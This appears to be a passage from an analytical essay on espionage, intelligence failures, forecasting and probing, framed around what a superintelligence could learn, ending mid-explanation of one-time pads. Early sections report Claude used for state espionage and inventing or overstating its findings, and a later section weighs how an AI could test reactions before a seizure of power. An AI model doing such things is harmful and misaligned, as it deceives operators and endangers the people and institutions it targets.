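Espionage can obtain plans, designs and private assessments that reconnaissance cameras cannot capture. An attacker that hides its forces must still write orders for them, and a rival who reads those orders may not need to find the forces. In the Cold War, Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow design bureau, gave the CIA documents on Soviet fighter radars that, by a US Air Force estimate, saved about $2 billion in research. Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish colonel, passed on the Warsaw Pact's war plans. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who secretly worked for Britain, reported in the early 1980s that Soviet leaders really feared a surprise nuclear attack, though many Western officials had taken their public statements to that effect as propaganda.

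A stolen war plan is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because armies plan for wars they never fight. In the 1930s the US Army kept a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. If a general staff always has an invasion plan before an invasion, and also has one in half the years without an invasion, then finding the plan only doubles the odds that an invasion is coming (a likelihood ratio of 2). An order that sets a date is much stronger evidence, but it may not exist until shortly before the attack.

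### What AI has changed

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

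Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If that means five, about one attempt in six succeeded. At that rate, a spy who tries 30 organisations has a 99.6 per cent chance of getting into at least one if the attempts are independent, but only about a one in six chance of getting into the particular organisation that holds the file they need.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check every result. Acting on a false report can do more harm than having no report. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

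Attackers have since automated more of their work. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the tools in that attack gained speed but lost stealth, leaving conspicuous traces. Such traces may not matter much to a thief who wants money, but they matter to a spy, because a victim who knows that someone has read a plan can change it.

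The largest espionage case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) involved a group whose methods and targets matched those of Russian state spies. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including some that it only scouted or planned to attack. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. Within several days it had worked out the system's design, parts and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. It also took email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

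The group's AI tools extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If only 1 per cent of a 300-gigabyte haul were text, it would still contain about 500 million words, which would take one analyst about 17 years of working days to read. A spy agency with human readers would have to guess which files mattered, but AI systems can read all of them.

AI has also made it harder to infer who is behind an attack. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was responsible, but Anthropic found that a lone activist, loosely connected criminals and a state spy could all run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Sophistication is now about as likely with one kind of attacker as with another, so it is weak evidence of who carried out the attack.

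In October 2026 the security company Cathedral showed that a company's secrets can be easier to reach through its suppliers' software than through its own. Cathedral's AI agents tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that invites outsiders to report weaknesses. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to business software from other suppliers. By Cathedral's account, its agents found a way in through that software in under 12 hours. Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) reports that they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

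The agents reached business contact details for some customers and partners. Anthropic says that they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Anthropic also says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral disclosed all its testing.

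A company can secure its designs, but its staff discuss plans and problems in ordinary office software. A rival that read those discussions could learn what the company expected to build and what worried its staff, even without obtaining a model. Yet states with excellent access to an opponent's secrets have suffered some of the worst surprises in modern history.

### Pearl Harbor and the unread messages

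By late 1941 the United States could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher. Officials in Washington knew that Tokyo had set a deadline for negotiations at the end of November, that Japanese troop convoys were heading for South-East Asia, and that Japanese embassies had orders to destroy their codes. On 27 November they sent commanders in the Pacific a war warning, which suggested that Japan might attack the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay peninsula or Borneo. On 7 December, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 Americans.

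In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter divided the evidence into signals, which pointed to the attack, and noise, which was misleading or irrelevant. She argued that Washington had plenty of signals but even more noise, and that the signals stood out only in hindsight.

Her best example is a message from September 1941, in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. The request now looks like preparation for bombing, but Tokyo was also asking about ships at Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. Suppose an analyst gave an attack on Pearl Harbor a 2 per cent chance, and thought such a request three times as likely if Japan was planning one. The message would raise that estimate to about 6 per cent. That might have justified more air patrols, but Admiral Husband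 Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, never saw the message, and he had too few aircraft to search in every direction each day.

The historian David Kahn objected that the real problem was a shortage of signals. None of the messages that Americans read in time mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, and Tokyo had not even told its ambassadors in Washington about the plan. But some unread messages were much more revealing. On 6 December the Honolulu consulate told Tokyo that the harbour had no barrage balloons and that there was probably still a good opportunity for a surprise attack. The Americans intercepted this message but did not translate it until 8 December.

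The US Navy had also intercepted thousands of messages in a Japanese naval code that its small team of codebreakers could not yet read. When codebreakers read them after the war, they found hints of a carrier force preparing for a long voyage and for torpedo attacks on anchored ships. Six months after Pearl Harbor, the Navy could read enough of the code to ambush the Japanese carriers near Midway. An AI system that could immediately decode and translate the intercepted messages would therefore have had a good chance of preventing the surprise.

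### Stalin's eighty-four warnings

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with more than three million soldiers. Adolf Hitler had signed the invasion directive six months earlier, and Soviet agents had stolen much of the secret before the attack. In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), Barton Whaley counted 84 separate warnings. Britain and the United States passed on some of them. Others came from Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, and from an officer in the German air ministry. When the officer reported in mid-June that preparations were complete and the attack could come at any time, Joseph Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report and called the source a "disinformer".

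Stalin knew about the German build-up but thought Hitler would not start a second war before defeating Britain. He expected an ultimatum first, demanding grain, oil or territory, and suspected the British were inventing warnings to draw him into their war. German deception encouraged the idea of an ultimatum. Germany had also postponed the attack from its original date in May, which discredited the sources who had reported that date.

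The build-up alone could not show whether Hitler planned an attack or an ultimatum. He would have needed roughly the same divisions on the border to make an ultimatum credible, so their presence had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Other evidence favoured an attack. In June, the German embassy in Moscow was burning documents, and German merchant ships were leaving Soviet ports. Hitler had also made no demands, which blackmail would have required. A careful reasoner would probably have put the chance of an attack high enough to justify bringing Soviet forces to full readiness.

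That reasoner would still have had to persuade Stalin. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, sent Stalin a report that described the German plan of attack quite accurately but concluded that rumours of war that spring were probably British or German disinformation. Golikov's predecessors had been arrested and shot, which gave him a strong reason to agree with Stalin, and a better analyst in his post would have had the same reason.

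### The Israeli concept

Israel had a source close to the top of the Egyptian government, Ashraf Marwan, who was the son-in-law of the former president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Israeli military intelligence concluded from his documents and other evidence that Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers or missiles that could strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the concept". It was probably correct at first. But in October 1972 Anwar Sadat, Nasser's successor, told his generals that he would fight a limited war with the weapons he had.

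In the autumn of 1973, Egyptian and Syrian troops gathered on Israel's borders. King Hussein of Jordan warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, on 25 September. In early October the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of both countries. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought the Egyptian movements were part of an exercise and still considered war unlikely. On the night of 5 October, Marwan warned that the attack would come the next day. Israeli leaders expected it at sunset, but it began at two in the afternoon of 6 October, before most of their reserves had mobilised. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

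Zeira's confidence had some basis. Israel had gone on alert that spring, at considerable expense, although he thought war unlikely, and no attack came. Uri Bar-Joseph writes in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that Israel also had secret listening devices in Egypt, which Zeira mostly kept switched off. Other leaders believed the devices were working and were reassured by the lack of warning from them, but that silence was evidence of peace only if the devices would have picked up preparations for war.

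A better reasoner would have asked how probable each new fact was if the concept was wrong. The evacuation of Soviet families was hard to explain by an exercise, and should have moved the odds sharply towards war. Even so, few Egyptians could have confirmed that war was coming. According to the Israeli general and historian Chaim Herzog, about 95 per cent of captured Egyptian soldiers had learned only on the morning of 6 October that they were going to war. If questioned a day earlier, they would have honestly described an exercise.

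### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

By October 2021, according to a Washington Post reconstruction, US intelligence had a detailed picture of a Russian plan to invade Ukraine from several directions and seize Kyiv. American officials sent the director of the CIA to Moscow to warn the Kremlin, and published much of what they knew. For months they also said that Vladimir Putin might not have made a final decision. On 18 February 2022, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. Russia invaded six days later.

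French and German officials could see the same troops, but many doubted that Putin would use them. The head of the French armed forces later said French analysts had thought Russia's losses would be too heavy to make conquering Ukraine worthwhile. They were right about the losses, but Putin did not share their estimate. To predict a decision, an analyst needs to know what the decision-maker believes, and those beliefs may be badly mistaken.

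US intelligence made the opposite error. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The Russian advance on the capital failed, and Russia withdrew from the area within six weeks. Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate that he had doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong.

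Some of this uncertainty was avoidable. In December 2021 the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that a third of Ukrainians said they would resist a Russian invasion with weapons. Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien argue in *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024) that outside experts counted Russian equipment but paid too little attention to how well the army could use it, and underrated Ukraine for similar reasons. A better reasoner could have given Kyiv a much higher chance of holding out, but could not have learned the outcome from stolen secrets, because millions of people, including Ukraine's president, had yet to decide whether to stay and fight.

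### Are intelligence failures inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. He found that in the best-known cases, the people who collect information seldom make the worst mistakes. Analysts make some of them, but the leaders who receive the analysis make most. Evidence is usually ambiguous, and everyone interprets it through existing beliefs, since nobody can make sense of thousands of reports without some idea of what to expect. These expectations are usually right, which makes them hard to abandon when they are wrong.

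Betts also thought that most remedies create new problems. If analysts give firm answers, they hide real doubt, but if they list every possibility, leaders ignore the list or choose the possibility they prefer. Appointing someone to argue against the majority works until the role becomes a ritual. Warning more readily produces more false alarms. If a surprise attack would do 50 times as much harm as a needless mobilisation, and mobilising would prevent all of that harm, it is worth mobilising whenever the chance of attack exceeds 2 per cent. At that threshold, 49 alarms in 50 are false, and after a dozen false alarms leaders may ignore the next warning.

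A true warning can also look false afterwards. If Putin had called off his invasion because the Americans had exposed it, many people would have concluded that the Americans had imagined the threat. This makes it hard to measure how often intelligence succeeds. Betts's cases, like the four above, are mostly failures. They support his claim that some failures will always occur, but they do not show that any particular failure was inevitable.

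His causes differ in how much a better reasoner could do about them.

| Cause of failure | Example | What better reasoning could do |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | The Honolulu message that waited two days for translation | Remove most of it by reading everything at once |
| Fixed beliefs | The Israeli concept | Remove most of it, if the reasoner has no fixed beliefs of its own |
| Leaders who reject a warning | Stalin's reply to his agent in Berlin | Nothing, unless it can persuade the leader or makes the decision itself |
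| Ambiguous evidence | German divisions that suited both an attack and an ultimatum | Identify which further observation would settle the matter |
| Unmade decisions | Ukrainians' choice to stay and fight | Improve the odds, but not find an answer that does not exist yet |

A superintelligence that made its own decisions would avoid the problem Golikov had, because it would not have to please a leader. But present AI systems do not reliably escape fixed beliefs. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether the language model Llama could predict escalation in seven conflicts that receive little news coverage, including those in Myanmar, South Sudan and Yemen. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was right in about a quarter of them. It had apparently learned that these were violent places and did not distinguish one month from another. Zeira made a similar mistake when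 he did not adjust a usually correct belief about Egypt after the evidence changed. Stronger models may well do better than Llama did.

### What forecasting contests can measure

Forecasting contests are a fairer test of better reasoning than famous surprises, because people and AI systems state their probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. Contests usually use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and someone who foresees everything with certainty scores 0.

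Let p be the best probability that anyone could work out from the available evidence, and q the probability that a forecaster gives. The forecaster's expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Better reasoning can shrink only the second term. Suppose the evidence supports a 30 per cent chance of invasion. A forecaster who says 50 per cent can expect a score of 0.25. A perfect reasoner would say 30 per cent and expect 0.21, which only new evidence could lower.

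ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.096 on it and the general public about 0.121. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The public therefore removed about half of that baseline error, and superforecasters removed another tenth, leaving nearly four-tenths. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from imperfect reasoning and how much from questions that the available evidence could not settle.

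AI systems have recently caught up with the experts on this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which often require judgement about one-off events.

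Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute accepts that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although earlier experiments showed that teams do better. Good Judgment also objects that few of the questions cover the new geopolitical situations its clients ask about. One question labelled a market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup.

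A newer contest partly answers the first two objections, because people and AI systems forecast the same questions over the same period. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate Metaculus tournament. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those bots.

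These results are stronger evidence than tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI beat superforecasters, because the outcomes were already known and might have leaked into the information the systems used.

The best current evidence suggests that AI systems are about as good as the best human forecasters at questions of this kind. They have improved rapidly, but this does not show that they can predict much more than those forecasters can. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants, human and AI, with the market prices they had been shown. After correction for the number of entrants tested, none had reliably beaten the price. The best systems may be estimating the odds themselves, or mostly repeating the market's estimate.

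If the best people, the best machines and the markets all reach similar scores, they may be close to the limit of what public evidence can reveal. They may also share the same blind spots. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how well social events can be predicted, but says that nobody knows where it is. The bots' progress against the professionals slowed between spring and summer 2026, but by then they had almost matched them, and two seasons are too few to show whether the bots will overtake them.

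A government deciding whether to threaten Putin in 2021 would also have needed to estimate how a threat would change the chance of an invasion. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers have not yet tested properly. Conditional forecasts are harder to score than ordinary ones because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

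## What can be learned by provoking a response?

A probing action is an act done at least partly to see how the other side or the world responds. It can create a situation in which rival explanations predict different results. For example, a government that wants to know how an opponent would react to a large threat can make a small one first. Suppose an alarm at a border post would bring either a whole battalion or nobody. The post looks the same on quiet nights in both cases, so even a year of watching gives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, which favors neither possibility. Sending three people to rattle the fence could settle the question in an hour.

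Acting also helps to separate causes from coincidences. Suppose the guard at the post doubles every Monday, when a supply convoy arrives. The extra guards may come because of the convoy, or the two may share a timetable. Someone who can make the convoy come on a Thursday can find out by checking whether the guard doubles that day.

### The water shortage at Midway

In May 1942, American codebreakers were reading parts of Japanese naval messages about a coming attack on "AF". Analysts in Hawaii and Australia were sure that AF was Midway, an atoll with a US air base about 1,200 miles north-west of Pearl Harbor. Pruitt writes on the History Channel's website that AF had appeared in a Japanese plane's report on the weather near Midway that March. Some officers in Washington thought AF meant Samoa, Hawaii or the US west coast, and the Navy's codebreakers there doubted that it was a place name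 at all.

In *A Priceless Advantage* (1993) and a later article, *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, the historian Frederick Parker describes how codebreakers at Pearl Harbor tested the idea that "AF" meant Midway.

1. Jasper Holmes, an analyst at Pearl Harbor, knew how Midway produced its fresh water and that an undersea cable linked the atoll to Hawaii. He suggested that Midway should report a breakdown.
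2. Pearl Harbor sent the instruction by cable, where the Japanese could not hear it.
3. Midway complained by radio, without using a code, that it was short of water.
4. Japanese listeners picked up the complaint, and naval intelligence in Tokyo reported in code that the AF air unit had only enough water for two weeks.
5. American codebreakers in Melbourne decoded that report and circulated it on 22 May.

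The reply was close to conclusive, because a report of Midway's invented shortage was very unlikely to mention AF if AF were somewhere else. Silence would have been much weaker evidence. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, wrote that month that his listeners picked up 60 per cent of Japanese messages and decoded 40 per cent of those. A single Japanese report therefore had about a 24 per cent chance of reaching him. An officer who put the chance that AF was Midway at 80 per cent should have lowered it only to 75 per cent after hearing nothing, even if the Japanese were certain to report the shortage.

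By Parker's dates, Nimitz acted before the reply arrived. By 16 May he already expected an attack on Midway, and on 18 May he hurried his carriers back to Pearl Harbor and sent submarines to search north-west of the atoll. The NSA writes instead that he could not commit his limited forces on a hunch, and its brochure *Battle Midway* has him start planning his ambush after the reply. The reply probably mattered more to the doubters in Washington, though Parker found no record of how they reacted. He also found no record of the order to Midway, but Donald Showers, a retired admiral, later wrote to Parker that he was at the next desk when Holmes proposed the plan.

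### Expected information gain

An agent can compare possible probes by their expected information gain. This is the agent's uncertainty about the hidden fact before the probe, measured in bits, minus its average uncertainty afterwards, and it equals the mutual information between the hidden fact and the probe's result. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) traces the use of this measure in choosing experiments to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

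Suppose a target is on one of 16 squares, all equally likely, so 4 bits are missing. A look at 4 squares has a 1 in 4 chance of revealing the target, which would leave nothing missing. Otherwise 12 squares remain, leaving log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, missing. On average 0.75 × 3.6 = 2.7 bits remain, so the look gains about 1.3 bits. A look at 8 squares finds the target half the time and otherwise leaves 3 bits missing, so it gains 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 bits.

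Knowing the target's habits changes where to look. If two of the squares each have a 25 per cent chance of holding the target and the other 14 share the rest equally, looking at those two gains 1.5 bits, compared with only 0.9 for looking at any four of the others.

Mistaken answers reduce the gain. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give the formula for a yes-or-no question to someone who answers wrongly with probability ε. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and h is the entropy of a yes-or-no question, the expected gain is

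h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε).

The best yes-or-no question is one whose two answers are equally likely. It yields one bit if the answers are always correct, and 0.531 bits if 10 per cent of them are wrong. At that error rate, finding one square among 16 would take at least seven or eight questions instead of four.

On the figures above, the Midway ruse had an expected gain of only 0.07 bits, because it would most likely have drawn no reply. It was still a good probe, since it required just two short messages and a reply would have settled the dispute.

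### A chess game scored only on information

In most games with hidden information, such as Stratego and Fog of War chess, players seek information as a means to another goal, so it is hard to tell a probe from an ordinary attack. *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) removes this difficulty with a version of chess without captures, in which each player tries to locate the other's king.

Every piece moves one square in any direction and reveals the squares around it. Rooks and bishops also reveal squares along the lines on which they move in ordinary chess, and pawns block the opponent's view. On each turn, a player moves one piece, then their own king, and then distributes 100 per cent of probability over the board. The player scores the percentage placed on the opposing king's square. Each player has 25 turns.

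Murphy began with a simple program that moves its pieces to uncover as many squares as possible, treats all unseen squares as equally likely and moves its king at random. He then tested two changes separately. First, he trained a small neural network on 10,000 games to estimate where the opponent's king was, and had the program choose the moves with the highest expected information gain under those estimates. This raised the program's score. Second, he had the network estimate which squares the opponent could see, and had the king move to the least visible one. This lowered the opponent's score and left the opponent less certain. The program with both changes was the strongest of the hand-written ones.

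Another program learned its moves by trial and error and beat all the others. Its hardest opponent was the program that estimated the opposing king's position but moved its own king at random. The program that also hid its king was easier to beat. Murphy presumes that the trained program exploited the predictability of programs that hid their kings. If a king chooses at random among four unseen squares, its opponent lacks 2 bits of information about its position, but if it always takes the least visible square, an opponent that can work out which square that is knows where the king went.

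Late in the game, the trained program also moved in ways that its opponents' estimates did not predict, because those estimates came from games in which kings moved at random. The programs were small and played only one another, but their results suggest that a model of an opponent's habits helps a searcher only until the opponent changes them.

### Learning or earning

InfoChess players who look in one place give up only the chance to look elsewhere. In most contests, an agent that uses a turn to learn also gives up something it could have gained. Suppose a convoy captain has a safe route that delivers 50 tonnes a trip. A new route has a 30 per cent chance of delivering 100 tonnes on every trip and otherwise delivers 20, an average of 44. With one trip left, the captain should take the safe route. With two left, the captain should try the new route first, then use whichever route is better.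 The first trip delivers an average of 44 tonnes and the second an average of 65, for a total of 109, compared with 100 from taking the safe route twice.

Statisticians call such choices bandit problems, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. Engineers study a related problem called dual control, in which a controller must steer a machine while learning how it responds. A controller that steers too smoothly may never learn how the machine behaves in a sharp turn. In both cases, learning is worth more when the agent has longer to use what it learns.

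Grand and colleagues turned the trade-off into a rule for a version of Battleship in which a player may ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and fire up to 40 shots. Before each turn, a program finds the most informative question available and estimates the chance that the best shot would hit once that question was answered. It multiplies that chance by 0.95, because a later hit is worth slightly less, and asks the question only if the result exceeds the chance of a hit now. If the best shot now has a 40 per cent chance and a question would raise that to 45 per cent on average, the program asks, since 0.95 × 45 is about 43. If the question would raise it only to 41 per cent, the program shoots.

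With this rule and similar calculations for choosing questions and shots, the small model Llama-4-Scout beat human players in 82 per cent of matched games, up from 8 per cent. Without this help, 18.5 per cent of its questions could not have produced any new information. Better questions alone barely improved its shooting, because it made poor use of the answers.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) measured the same trade-off in a simulated laboratory. An AI agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. Each reading is off by about 7 per cent, so a high reading may be luck, and the agent must choose each time whether to try a new candidate or re-test a promising one. The best candidate is worth 8.76, and every agent starts from one worth 6.87.

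| Agent | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple rule: vary the best candidate so far | 24% | 7.87 |

All five models did worse than the simple rule, although Karim and Keon had tuned the rule's rate of re-testing in hindsight. The three models that re-tested most had run short of new candidates to suggest, and they re-tested less when given a list of candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored well but often chose a winner from a single reading. On one of two sets of real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol chose slightly better than the rule, but the difference may be due to chance.

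### Can AI agents choose good experiments?

Choosing an informative experiment seems to be harder for AI systems than interpreting one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) gave ten language models five simulated experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms was driving a chemical reaction. Nearly all the models kept good track of which mechanisms still fitted the data, but they differed much more in how well they designed experiments to distinguish between those mechanisms. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat two standard methods of choosing experiments but did worse than a program that simulated every mechanism and picked the experiment with the highest estimated information gain.

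Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, found a similar gap. Their agents had to find which variables directly affected an outcome, within a budget for observations and experiments. In the simpler of two settings, 94 per cent of the errors that the researchers could trace came from choosing the wrong experiments. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 experiments that changed one variable and held the others fixed, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 cases, but it found them in only 9 when the experiments let the other variables respond.

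Most probes in a contest resemble the second kind of experiment, because the prober can rarely hold everything else constant. If a battalion arrives after an attacker rattles the fence, the guards or a farmer may have called it. An attacker who plans to cut the guards' telephone line needs to know who made the call.

The best current models have overcome some of this weakness. GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes every time, and ran controlled experiments without being told to. A written five-step procedure made three weaker models run them too, but their success rates reached only 87, 73 and 40 per cent.

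Asking people seems to be harder. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans, in which someone else knew facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, and others sounded just as important but did not. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of those that did not. On the larger tasks, they showed no preference for the facts that mattered.

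A superintelligence would presumably do much better. Choosing probes may be one of its larger advantages, since even a fairly simple calculation of information gain made a weak model strong at Battleship. But none of these tests includes anyone who wants to hide the answer.

### What a probe costs

A probe takes time, during which an opportunity may pass, and it can show the opponent what the prober cares about. The Americans sent the instruction to Midway by cable to avoid this, but their wider effort nearly gave the ambush away. According to *A Priceless Advantage*, Japanese radio analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent and that US patrol planes were flying far from Midway. An American submarine just ahead of the Japanese troop transports also sent a long urgent message, which suggested it had found them. The analysts suspected that an American force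 was at sea. Their commander, Isoroku Yamamoto, had ordered radio silence and did not pass the warnings on to his carriers.

A prober can hide its interest by probing several places at once. An army that scouts eight beaches equally gives no hint of which one it will use, but it has to run eight reconnaissance missions to learn about one beach. In 1941, Tokyo's questions about ships at Manila and Panama made its question about Pearl Harbor look routine, whether or not anyone intended that.

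Probing can also change what it measures. An intruder who tries a stolen password may prompt its owner to replace it. If people rattle the fence every night, the guards may stop coming, and the prober will learn how they treat repeated false alarms, which may differ from how they would treat a real attack. If the opponent learns from each probe and changes its defences, the prober's findings may be out of date.

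The opponent can also answer falsely. The Midway ruse worked because the Japanese did not suspect a test. If they had, they could have reported the shortage under another place's code name and drawn the American carriers away. By the formula above, an answer that is wrong half the time gives no information, so an opponent can make questions useless without lying every time.

Fear of false answers can also do damage. Admiral Robert Theobald, who commanded the US naval force in Alaska, received accurate decoded reports of the Japanese plan to attack the Aleutian Islands. He thought the reports were a ruse and placed his main force 400 miles south of his base at Kodiak.

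### Radar modes saved for war

Some capabilities stay hidden however often an opponent probes. An air force may fly towards another country's border partly to make the defenders switch on their radars, so that the air force can record the signals and design ways to jam them. Defenders know this and keep some frequencies, signal patterns and procedures, called wartime reserve modes, unused until a war. These are most useful if the enemy first meets them in battle, because an enemy that knew of them beforehand could prepare against them.

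Suppose an analyst thinks a radar is equally likely to have a hidden mode or to lack one. If its crew will use only the ordinary mode in peacetime, every flight produces the same signals in both cases, so the expected information gain is zero no matter how many flights there are. Crews do make mistakes, however, and if each flight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing out the hidden mode by accident, 500 flights would have a 39 per cent chance of revealing it.

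A better reasoner could narrow the possibilities in other ways. The size and shape of an antenna limit the frequencies it can use efficiently, and a stolen manual or a captured radar might reveal the mode directly. Secrecy also handicaps the defender, because crews cannot practise freely with a mode they must not transmit, and the mode may work badly when they need it.

A probe can make a defender reveal a hidden capability only if the defender would lose more by holding it back than by revealing it. A convincing imitation of an all-out attack might create that situation, but the defender might then respond as it would to a real attack.

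### Acts that can be tried only once

This is also the difficulty with using small probes to predict the reaction to a decisive act, such as a disarming strike or a seizure of power. Suppose an opponent will tolerate provocations up to a hidden limit, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the decisive act has a size of 50. The act then has a 50 per cent chance of passing without a reaction. If small provocations up to size 10 bring no reaction, that chance rises only to 50 in 90, or 56 per cent.

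Larger probes reveal more but are more dangerous. If the opponent tolerates a provocation of size 40, the chance that it will also tolerate one of size 50 is 83 per cent, but reaching 40 carried a 40 per cent chance of crossing its limit. Overall, the chance of reaching 50 without a reaction is 50 per cent, whether the prober gets there in one step or fifty. Small steps help if the reaction to a small breach is mild enough for the prober to stop and retreat, but not if any breach means war.

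Even this example overstates what a probe can reveal, because it assumes that one fixed limit governs both small and large acts. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine almost without resistance, and Western countries responded with limited sanctions. Anyone who treated that as a test of how Ukraine would react to a full invasion would have been badly wrong in 2022, because the stakes were different and the seizure itself had led Ukraine to rebuild its army.

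The planning tasks of Tang and colleagues give a rough measure of how much agents rely on second chances. On the eight hardest of the textbook-sized tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans had an average loss of 0.67, where 0 means a perfect plan and 1 means a useless one. After up to two rejections and revisions, the loss fell to 0.14. On the larger tasks, revisions barely helped. The people in these tasks wanted the plan to succeed, so a first attempt against a capable opponent might well go worse.

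A superintelligence could rehearse a decisive act in simulation many times, but the simulation would be only as good as its assumptions about how people behave in a situation that has never occurred. Small probes can check those assumptions only in milder conditions. The superintelligence could test its own part in the act much more thoroughly. Before Pearl Harbor, Japanese pilots practised for months over a bay that resembled the harbour, and engineers adapted torpedoes to shallow water. The attack went much as planned. But Japan had no way to rehearse the American response, and many of its leaders hoped that early defeats would persuade the United States to negotiate.

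## How much can deliberate concealment withhold?

People who expect an opponent to watch, rob and probe them can prepare for it. They can encrypt their orders, hide in places chosen at random, or put off a decision until the last moment. Some of these methods work against any opponent, however intelligent, while others work only until someone finds a faster way to do a calculation. All of them also create difficulties for the people who use them.

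### A cipher that no intelligence can break

A one-time pad is a long list of random letters that a sender and a receiver share in advance. The sender uses each letter of the pad to shift one letter of the message along the alphabet, and never uses that part of the pad again. For example, a general might send the order NORTH when the next five letters of the pad are QXCML. The letters are numbered from 0 for A to 25 for Z, and the count returns to A after Z. N is 13 and Q is 16, which makes 29, or 3 after wrapping round, so N becomes D. The whole order becomes DLTFS.

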